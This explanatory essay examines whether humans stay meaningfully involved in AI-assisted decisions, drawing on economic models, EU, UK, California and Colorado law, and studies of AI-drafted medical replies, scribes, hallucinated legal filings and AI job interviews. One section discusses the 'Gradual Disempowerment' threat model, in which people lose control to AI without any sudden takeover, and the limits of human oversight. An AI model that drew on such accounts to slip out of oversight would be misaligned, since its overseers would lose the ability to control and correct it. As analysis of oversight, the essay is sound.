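| Employee | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

An employer might choose a less reliable AI than she could have, to keep the employee working. She might even choose one with a bias the employee dislikes, so that he makes an effort to avoid its recommendation. Either choice would probably be hard for a bank to justify to its customers. Planting errors for the employee to catch might have a similar effect on attention without making the tool worse. If the AI were perfect, the employer would not face this dilemma and would let the AI make the final decision.

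In the model, employees respond only to what a decision is worth to them and how much effort it takes. But a driver who could lose his licence, or who takes pride in his work, might stay alert even with an excellent AI. The model still shows a problem with relying on the law or company policy to keep people involved, because a rule that gives the officer the last word doesn't give her a reason to investigate.

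### Fewer places to check

Most work consists of several steps, and the checks between them also cost money. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that assigns each step to a person or to AI. AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the output of the last one. Checking a data scientist's report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it, but the longer chain is more likely to go wrong.

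The more reliable AI is at each step, the more steps it can do in a row without a person checking its work. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it completes three steps correctly 73% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 97% of the time, and a company may drop both checks between steps.

A chain of automated steps can also include one that a person does better. Suppose the bank's program collects the documents, decides whether a missing payslip matters, and drafts the letter. The officer is better at judging the payslip, but stopping the program to ask her takes time. If the program judges payslips well enough, the bank saves money by having her check only the finished letter. She is still involved, but she no longer sees the step that decided the refusal.

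Human involvement can drop suddenly even when AI improves gradually. Small improvements may have no effect for years, until AI becomes reliable enough to complete a longer chain of steps without review and the company removes several checks at once. Steady human involvement so far is therefore weak evidence that it will continue.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory with ratings of what AI can do, Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for, and lists of work steps in order. People used AI for consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it also did. AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. A language model produced some of the step orders, though the researchers also used business processes documented by practitioners.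 The results fit the theory, but they don't measure how carefully anyone checks the last step AI performs.

Automating some of a set of linked steps can also make the person who does the rest more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad task spoils the whole product. The worker can spend the time saved by automation on the remaining tasks. If a better tool raises the quality of a draft from 0.6 to 0.9, a 0.1 improvement in the officer's part raises the quality of the final product by 0.09 instead of 0.06. This gives the bank a reason to keep a good officer, if it lets her spend the saved time on her part of the work instead of sending her more letters.

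Companies may also stop short of full automation because automating the remaining work is too expensive. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, concludes that partial automation is often the economically rational long-run outcome, not just a transitional phase. That would follow if achieving the last few points of accuracy cost more than employing the person the system would replace.

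Human review also depends on a supply of experienced reviewers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes how senior staff might delegate work to AI and supervise its output instead of supervising junior colleagues. Catalini and colleagues worry that companies would then train too few people to become the next reviewers. They add that experts who record their knowledge for a company's AI help train their own replacement. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* also considers a more favourable outcome, in which companies keep entry-level jobs but fill them with work that requires judgment and evaluation.

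### Two forecasts

These incentives conflict, and two well-known forecasts disagree about which will prevail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. According to the summary in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect AI's large economic effects to come slowly, because developing methods, building applications and adopting them take different amounts of time. They also expect that people and organisations will mostly keep control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs.

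Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to lose influence without a sudden takeover by AI. Companies that keep strict human oversight would fall behind those that hand over more control, because AI is easy to copy, works without rest and faces fewer rules than human labour. As people come to expect automation, they and their employers would also invest less in human skills, making automation even more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work. Labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, but in their scenario it gradually falls towards zero.

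The forecasts imply different measurable outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about strict oversight and labour's share are inferences from their general view.

| What to measure | *AI as Normal Technology* | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of new AI abilities through the economy | Slow | Faster, because competitors force one another to adopt |
| Human work | More of it consists of controlling AI | AI replaces more of it, including decisions |
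| Companies with strict human oversight | Can remain competitive | Lose ground to others |
| Labour's share of national income | No collapse | Falls towards zero |

Jobs in AI supervision could multiply for a while even as people were becoming disempowered, so researchers would have to find out whether the supervisors still change outcomes. A fall in labour's share of income wouldn't be enough to show disempowerment either, since it can have other causes and people could still make the important decisions.

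Aghion and Tirole's distinction supports a serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. People may keep the right to decide, and may spend their whole working day supervising AI, while the system determines nearly every result. Anthropic's engineers already can't read most of what their agents write. A defender could answer that people can keep control without reading everything, because they can still set goals, limit what a system may do, test samples and switch it off. That answer depends on whether they notice when something has gone wrong and can bear the consequences of stopping the system.

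One can argue against Kulveit and colleagues that competition also makes expensive mistakes a disadvantage. A bank that has to pay for its wrongful refusals will lose money to a more careful rival if it drops a useful check. A rule that requires every bank to keep effective oversight also removes most of the advantage of dropping it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the rules, and they think AI may work too fast and on too large and complex a scale for people to oversee it.

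*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A collapse in wages might interrupt that progress, because companies could lose the customers whose spending pays for new AI, and voters could demand restrictions while they still had the power to get them. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which wages shrink in importance and people live well on investments or government payments. In that case, customers would keep spending, and voters might see little reason to object as they lost influence over economic decisions.

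## When does the law count a decision as human?

The law can require a company to keep a reviewer it would rather drop to save time or money. What the reviewer must do depends on the wording of the rule. Suppose software ranks a company's employees and lists 200 for dismissal, and a manager approves all 200 in an hour. If the rule requires only that a person be present, she satisfies it by clicking "approve". If it requires that she be able to intervene, it matters whether she could have removed a name from the list. If it requires her to examine each case, it matters what she read, and she had time to read only about 75 words in the 18 seconds she spent on each employee.

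She can meet all of these demands without changing an outcome. She could study every file for a day and still dismiss all 200 people. But if reviewers never change anything, a court may take that as a sign that the software decides.

### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the central rule, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards. The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights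 in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that these may include the right to obtain human intervention.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a bank can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click through the program's refusals. A token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

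In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) went further. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. It argued that it made no decisions because the banks decided whom to lend to. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a loan. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the bank often couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score.

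The banks' employees didn't change this. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, people may have been involved, but they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. The Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores and didn't investigate this itself (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if an applicant doesn't invoke it.

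The Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between decisions and scores wouldn't prove strong reliance, since the score may simply be good. Cases where the file contradicts the score are more informative. If the payslips show a steady income and the credit officer still refuses the loan because of a low score, she is relying on the score.

### Oversight by design in the AI Act

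The EU's AI Act sets additional rules for "high-risk" systems, including software for assessing creditworthiness or deciding on dismissals. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

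Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that people have the power to intervene. A dismissal program with clear explanations and a working override could satisfy it even if the manager never overrides anything. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires people to verify each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

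Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness alone may not help much, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the emphasis on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the manager's screen, but can't stop her employer from giving her only an hour to review 200 cases.

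The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until they apply, an employee in the EU who challenges an AI-ranked dismissal has to rely on the GDPR and ordinary employment law.

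### A review that replaces a label

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text was artificially generated or manipulated. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

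A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written report on a council election without a label if an editor reviews it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. This test is much easier to meet than copyright's human authorship rule, because the editor doesn't have to rewrite anything. But the exemption doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An editor who compares every figure with the official results and one who skims the headline could both claim it. Readers can't tell which kind of review a report received, because neither report carries a label.

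Editorial responsibility gives some protection because readers and courts know whom to blame for a false report. The exemption doesn't affect the bank's refusal letter or the dismissal notices, which aren't published to inform the public.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the version of the amended text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as performance at work.

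This makes the dismissal ranking itself relevant. The more the outcome depends on the software's evaluation of each employee, the harder it is to argue that the manager's involvement was meaningful. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or list the documents she has to read, though ministers can make regulations about what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Britain now generally allows solely automated decisions, with stricter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health records. The organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Data protection law could therefore allow an employer to automate many dismissals if it provided these safeguards afterwards, though employment law would still apply.

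### Two sets of rules in California

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail. The California Privacy Protection Agency lists them as approved on September 22, 2025, and the duties for automated decisions start on January 1, 2027. These duties apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), "substantially replaces" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

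Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the test for involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must analyse it together with whatever else bears on the case, and needs the authority to decide differently if the analysis calls for it. The manager may understand the ranking and have the power to reject it, but if she looked only at a list of names, she didn't analyse it.

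A business that passes the test does not have to follow the rules for automated decisions. Otherwise, it must notify people in advance, give them access to information about the decision, and generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. This gives businesses a reason to employ real reviewers, but also to exaggerate what those reviewers do. The definition in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, so adding a reviewer would have been a less reliable way to avoid the rules.

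On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate law on discipline and dismissal, which will apply from July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reprints the full text. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

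The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. Once someone has shown in a legal proceeding that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the output. This burden of proof matters because employees can rarely see the records that show how long a manager spent on their case.

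One weakness of the law is that it doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. Another is that corroboration may use the same data as the software. If the attendance system wrongly records medical leave as unexplained absence, a manager who checks the ranking against that system will find it confirmed. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints at Meta may have helped motivate the law. Employees there alleged that biased AI tools had disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave.

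An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed this, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The bill now leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $100,000 for the 200 dismissals if each counts once. Spending half an hour on each file would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour. An employer that considered only this penalty would therefore save money by reviewing the files if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 10%.

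Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors.

### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law will apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave that starting date.

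The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bill's examples include ranking and scoring people. It excludes tools that only draft or summarise information for human review. In the loan refusal, the bill would cover the scoring program but probably not the language model that drafts the letter.

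Under Colorado's law, unlike California's privacy regulations, having a human reviewer doesn't automatically exempt a system. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a business might still argue that the system has no material influence if a person reviews every output alongside the relevant inputs and exercises independent judgment. The manager's 18 seconds would hardly support that argument.

Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is the most demanding of those discussed here. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, understand the main factors behind the output, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". But the business has to offer this review only after an adverse decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The person must also request it, so someone who doesn't know how, or is too busy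 looking for another job, may never get a review.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and businesses usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can take them to court. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the department of law $46,190 for this work, assuming it would require less than half a full-time employee.

### Two hundred dismissals in an hour

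The table shows how the rules would apply if the manager had the authority to reject names but saw only the ranking, and nobody else examined the files. It covers a company that meets each rule's location and size requirements, and includes the postponed rules as if they were in force.

| Rule | Likely result | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decision, unlawful without an exception | What managers do when a file contradicts the ranking |
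| AI Act, Article 14 | The system could still comply | Whether she could understand, override and stop it |
| UK data protection law | No meaningful involvement, so safeguards apply | How much of the decision came from the ranking |
| California privacy regulations | No human involvement, so notice and other duties apply | What else she analysed besides the ranking |
| California SB 947 | Violation | A record of corroboration for each employee |
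| Colorado SB 26-189 | Initial approval permitted, with notice and review on request | Who reviewed the objections, and what they read |

SCHUFA doesn't fit the example perfectly, because in that case one company calculated the score and others used it. The comparison is close if the employer buys its ranking from an outside vendor. If the employer runs the software itself, a court can simply ask whether the manager's approval was more than a token gesture.

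The hour in the log could also be misleading. Suppose the software first listed 230 people, and the manager spent two weeks reading their files and talking to their supervisors before she removed 30 names. The hour would then cover only her final clicks. Her review would probably pass most of the tests, and the 30 removed names would show that it had an effect. A longer logged time could mislead too, because she could keep 200 files open for a week without reading them.

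The time per case is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't settle the question. Investigators would need to know which documents she opened and when, what she could see, and whether she had ever rejected a recommendation. They should also find out what would have happened if she had rejected one. If she had to dismiss exactly 200 people and could save one only by naming another, she had less power to intervene than the override button suggests. A court could also ask her why each of ten randomly chosen employees had to be dismissed. If she can cite only their rank, she probably didn't examine their cases.

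### Does a required reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do reliably. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might have had to abandon an inaccurate program can adopt it with the assurance that a person will check the results.

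Green argues that oversight rules also shift blame. When the program makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output, although they chose the program and set her workload. In the dismissal example, the company could blame the manager for 200 careless approvals after giving her an hour to make them.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review and approve the plan. The proposal concerns governments, but a company could also test whether its managers notice employees wrongly listed for dismissal before it lets them approve real dismissals.

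There is still a good case for keeping the rules that require human review, even where that review is weak, because a company free to drop its reviewer may not replace her with anything better. A person who hears an appeal can also learn facts that the software didn't have, such as that an employee's sales fell because he was covering for a sick colleague. An appeal is therefore more promising than a second look at the same ranking.

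Some of the newer laws also make it harder to shift the blame. SB 947 penalises the employer rather than the manager. In discrimination cases, Colorado divides fault between the software's developer and the company that uses it, and generally voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to its other requirements, such as accuracy, so a provider can't excuse a bad system by pointing to the person who oversees it.

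These provisions address Green's objection about blame better than the one about ability. None of the laws expressly requires employers to measure how many wrongful dismissals their reviewers would catch.

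## Are people kept in consequential decisions, and do they decide?

A legal requirement for human review doesn't show what reviewers do in practice. Doctors, lawyers and employers already use generative AI in work that affects people's health, legal position and jobs. In medicine, software logs show what doctors did with AI drafts. Judges' orders show what happened after people filed documents containing AI errors. In hiring, a large experiment measured what changed when AI took over job interviews.

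### Replies to patients

In the spring of 2024, a large Dutch academic hospital began using GPT-4 to draft answers to questions patients sent through its online portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 doctors there for 16 weeks. Each doctor saw the draft next to the patient's message and could start from it or from a blank page. The software didn't let anyone send a draft immediately, so a person was involved in all 919 replies.

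| What the doctor did | Replies | Median time from reading to sending |
|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft but kept less than 10% | 302 | 171 seconds |
| Started from the draft and kept 10% or more | 227 | 153 seconds |

Doctors opened the draft for 58% of replies but kept a noticeable part of it in only about a quarter. In those replies, the median overlap with the draft was 86% of the words. The 10% cutoff is not clear-cut, because the study's two measures of overlap give different results. By the second measure, the replies in the middle row still shared a median of 58% of their words with the draft, so doctors may have used more of the drafts than the table suggests.

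The drafts didn't save a significant amount of time. Doctors who kept the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing than those who started from a blank page, but took 19 seconds longer to start because they had more to read. Use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. Neurologists started from the draft for 95% of their replies and oncologists for 21%, although the model had the same instructions for all specialties.

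Some changes affected the medical advice as well as the wording. In one example, the draft told a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The doctor changed this to four weeks and mentioned further tests in case the value was high. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the drafts were safe to use, but they did not check the messages patients received for errors. They measured how much doctors changed the drafts and how long the doctors took.

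The Dutch doctors were comparatively willing to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the trials with real patients, doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. They often felt the drafts reduced their workload, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

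The low rates of use are some evidence that doctors exercised judgment, since a doctor who approved everything would have kept far more text. But these studies used models that are now old. As drafts improve, doctors will probably keep more of them, and it's impossible to tell from a log whether a doctor who keeps a whole draft has checked it.

### Notes of the visit

Many doctors now also use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The scribe's note has more influence on later decisions than a drafted message, because other doctors rely on it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up.

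Time savings from scribes are modest but better documented than those from drafted messages. The same review describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time than the other clinicians. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, so some of the time saved may have gone into more work.

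When doctors start using a digital scribe, part of the time they save on notes can come from changes unrelated to the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes 3,442 doctors whose time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit after they started using one. Among doctors without a scribe, it fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, a reduction about 12 seconds smaller. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in workload but judged most of the studies to be of low quality.

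In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which covers 10,336 emergency visits, doctors spent an average of 173 seconds per visit on notes with an AI scribe and 254 seconds without one. They may have saved those 81 seconds by typing less, which is the purpose of the tool, or by checking less, and the time measurements don't show which. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites some evidence that doctors do work on the drafts. In a comparison of 710 emergency visits, doctors added more text to notes drafted by AI than to notes written by human scribes. The AI notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

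*Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples of AI scribe errors that doctors at a Dutch cardiology clinic caught. The scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. Even a reader without medical training could see that something is wrong with those sentences. The doctors also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about a past cancer. That line looks normal in a medical record, and a colleague reading it later might take it for a cardiologist's recommendation.

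The clinic stresses that doctors remain fully responsible for what they sign. But timings and lists of corrected mistakes can't show how many errors remain in signed notes, so it is unknown whether doctors at work do better than those in Biro and colleagues' experiment, most of whom missed the planted errors.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people who represent themselves use AI to find precedents and draft their arguments, and the tools sometimes invent court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most complete database of the problem. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

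Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only after a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin finds the decisions through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels them.

It is tempting to read the database as a measure of how often AI misleads lawyers, but an error rate would require two numbers that nobody has:

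error rate = AI-assisted filings with invented material ÷ all AI-assisted filings

The database gives only a minimum for the first number. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The second number is unknown because people generally don't have to say that they used AI. *Handling Hallucinations*, from the UNC Law Library, cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, but that range describes the tools' answers before anyone has decided what to file.

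The database also contains only cases in which human review failed or never happened. A lawyer who looks up ten citations, finds that two don't exist and deletes them will never appear in it, so it can't show how often lawyers' reviews succeed.

Even the trend is unclear. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. But his total grew by 879 between May 17 and November 23, while the quarterly figures account for only about 700 new cases in that period. He was probably still adding older decisions, so the counts for the most recent quarters may also rise.

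The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 of the errors, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were real cases described wrongly, and 20% were false quotations. People representing themselves were involved in 60% of the American cases. They have no lawyer to check the tool's output before it reaches the court, and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that many turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

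### A brief that several people could have stopped

A Louisiana case shows how an invented quotation can get past people whose job includes catching it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a lawyer in a personal injury case used Claude to write a motion asking the court to exclude some evidence. A law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft.

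Human review had worked up to that point. The lawyer knew the tool had invented quotations in this document, and he could have looked up each of the others. Instead he asked Claude to correct the errors, believed it had done so, and filed the result without reviewing it.

Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotes that either didn't appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In his order of May 18, 2026, he wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. He still granted part of the motion.

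The clerk's work had little effect because the second draft never came back to her or anyone else. The lawyer was involved throughout, and the brief could not have reached the court without him, but he put almost no effort into the version that was filed. The judge ended up checking it at public expense. His ruling on the motion was the only consequential decision in this episode. He made it himself, and he was able to separate the invented support from the sound parts of the argument. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

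*Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, involved a similar mistake. In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers cited several decisions that the airline's lawyers couldn't find. When asked about them, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted apparent copies, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases instead of correcting the record. In both cases, the lawyers used the tool that had made the mistake to check or repair it.

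A judge can catch invented quotations in a brief by checking them against the law reports, which exist independently of it. Decisions become harder to correct when the AI tool is also the main source of facts.

### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied such a case at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March 7 and June 7, 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 13,557 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent called Anna. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two.

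Anna, the AI interviewer, used the same interview guide as the recruiters. At the start, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of their English and analytical skills. A recruiter with access to the recording, the transcript and the test results then decided whether to make an offer. When a recruiter had conducted the interview, that same recruiter made the decision.

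The table converts the results to outcomes per 1,000 eligible applications.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Most of the second increase came from more people accepting offers, though those who accepted were also about 6% more likely to last the month. In a survey, only 15% of recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 48% had predicted worse retention. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

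Part of the difference may come from how much the interviews covered. Anna, the AI interviewer, covered a median of nine of the 14 possible topics, compared with five for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. But the AI crashed in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to an AI.

A month in the job is a limited measure of a good hire. These were also entry-level positions with high turnover, so the results may not apply to hiring for a job such as surgeon. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company as chief AI economist.

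The recruiters clearly used some judgment of their own rather than approving whatever the AI had collected. They scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than those they had conducted themselves, but relied on those scores less when deciding whom to hire. Among applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about ten percentage points if a recruiter had conducted the interview, and by about seven if the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

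Still, the experiment can't show whether the recruiters made good decisions. Jabarian and Henkel measured only the effect of changing the interviewer. A person made the final decision on every applicant who completed the process, so there is no comparison group in which the AI decided or the firm hired everyone above a certain test score.

### Deciding on what the machine found out

The hiring results also show that an AI can affect who gets a job without making the hiring decisions. The same PSG recruiters, with the same instructions, chose among randomly assigned applicants for the same jobs. They made about ten more offers per 1,000 applications when the AI conducted the interviews.

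Suppose an applicant hasn't worked for two years because she was caring for her father. A good interviewer asks about the gap, and the recruiter learns that she is reliable and free to work again. If the interviewer doesn't ask, the recruiter sees an unexplained gap and a risk that she will leave. The recruiter can still overrule any score, but the recording and transcript won't explain the gap.

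An AI interviewer influences the decision through the questions it asks, the follow-ups it skips and when it ends the conversation. If it also writes a summary, it selects what to include. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that an AI can hold a fluent conversation while asking irrelevant questions or rewarding a way of speaking unrelated to the job. The transcript would look complete even if the interview had these faults.

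Human interviewers have the same power, and Jabarian and Henkel's results suggest that PSG's recruiters often used it less thoroughly than the AI. But human interviewers differ, so a question that one recruiter never asks affects only the applicants she meets. An AI that never asks about care for relatives disadvantages the same kind of applicant thousands of times. The recruiters who decide are also unlikely to notice, because every file lacks the same information.

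In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the recruiter keeps formal authority (the right to decide), but some of the real authority (effective control over the decision) passes to whoever designed the interview. She keeps more real authority if she has another source of information. The language test was such a source at PSG, as were the law reports in Louisiana. A doctor who signs a note after a consultation remembers the patient, but a colleague who reads it six months later has only the note, unless he asks the patient again.

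Human involvement also depends on how much of the available information people use. Jabarian and Henkel's recruiters had access to recordings, but Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes most final decisions as based on AI-generated transcripts. Reading a transcript is faster than listening to a recording, but a transcript leaves out hesitation and tone and may contain transcription errors.

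### Does the argument from creative work hold?

People were present in all three settings, but mostly not because early users of generative AI had selected, edited and checked its output. Their presence therefore does not confirm the argument that this early practice will keep people involved in consequential decisions.

Users selected and edited output to varying degrees. Midjourney's users often chose among pictures but rarely revised one at length, and the participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment who edited ChatGPT's text spent only about three minutes on it on average. Because the tools often required a choice, these habits don't show that users wanted a person to make it.

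In medicine and hiring, institutions made human involvement compulsory. The Dutch hospital's software blocked doctors from sending drafts directly, and PSG reserved the decision for its recruiters. Judges punish lawyers who file what they haven't read. Doctors' involvement under such rules doesn't show that they would keep checking drafts if the software let them send one with a single click. People could also remain in these decisions even if users stopped checking generated posters altogether, because the rules don't depend on users' habits.

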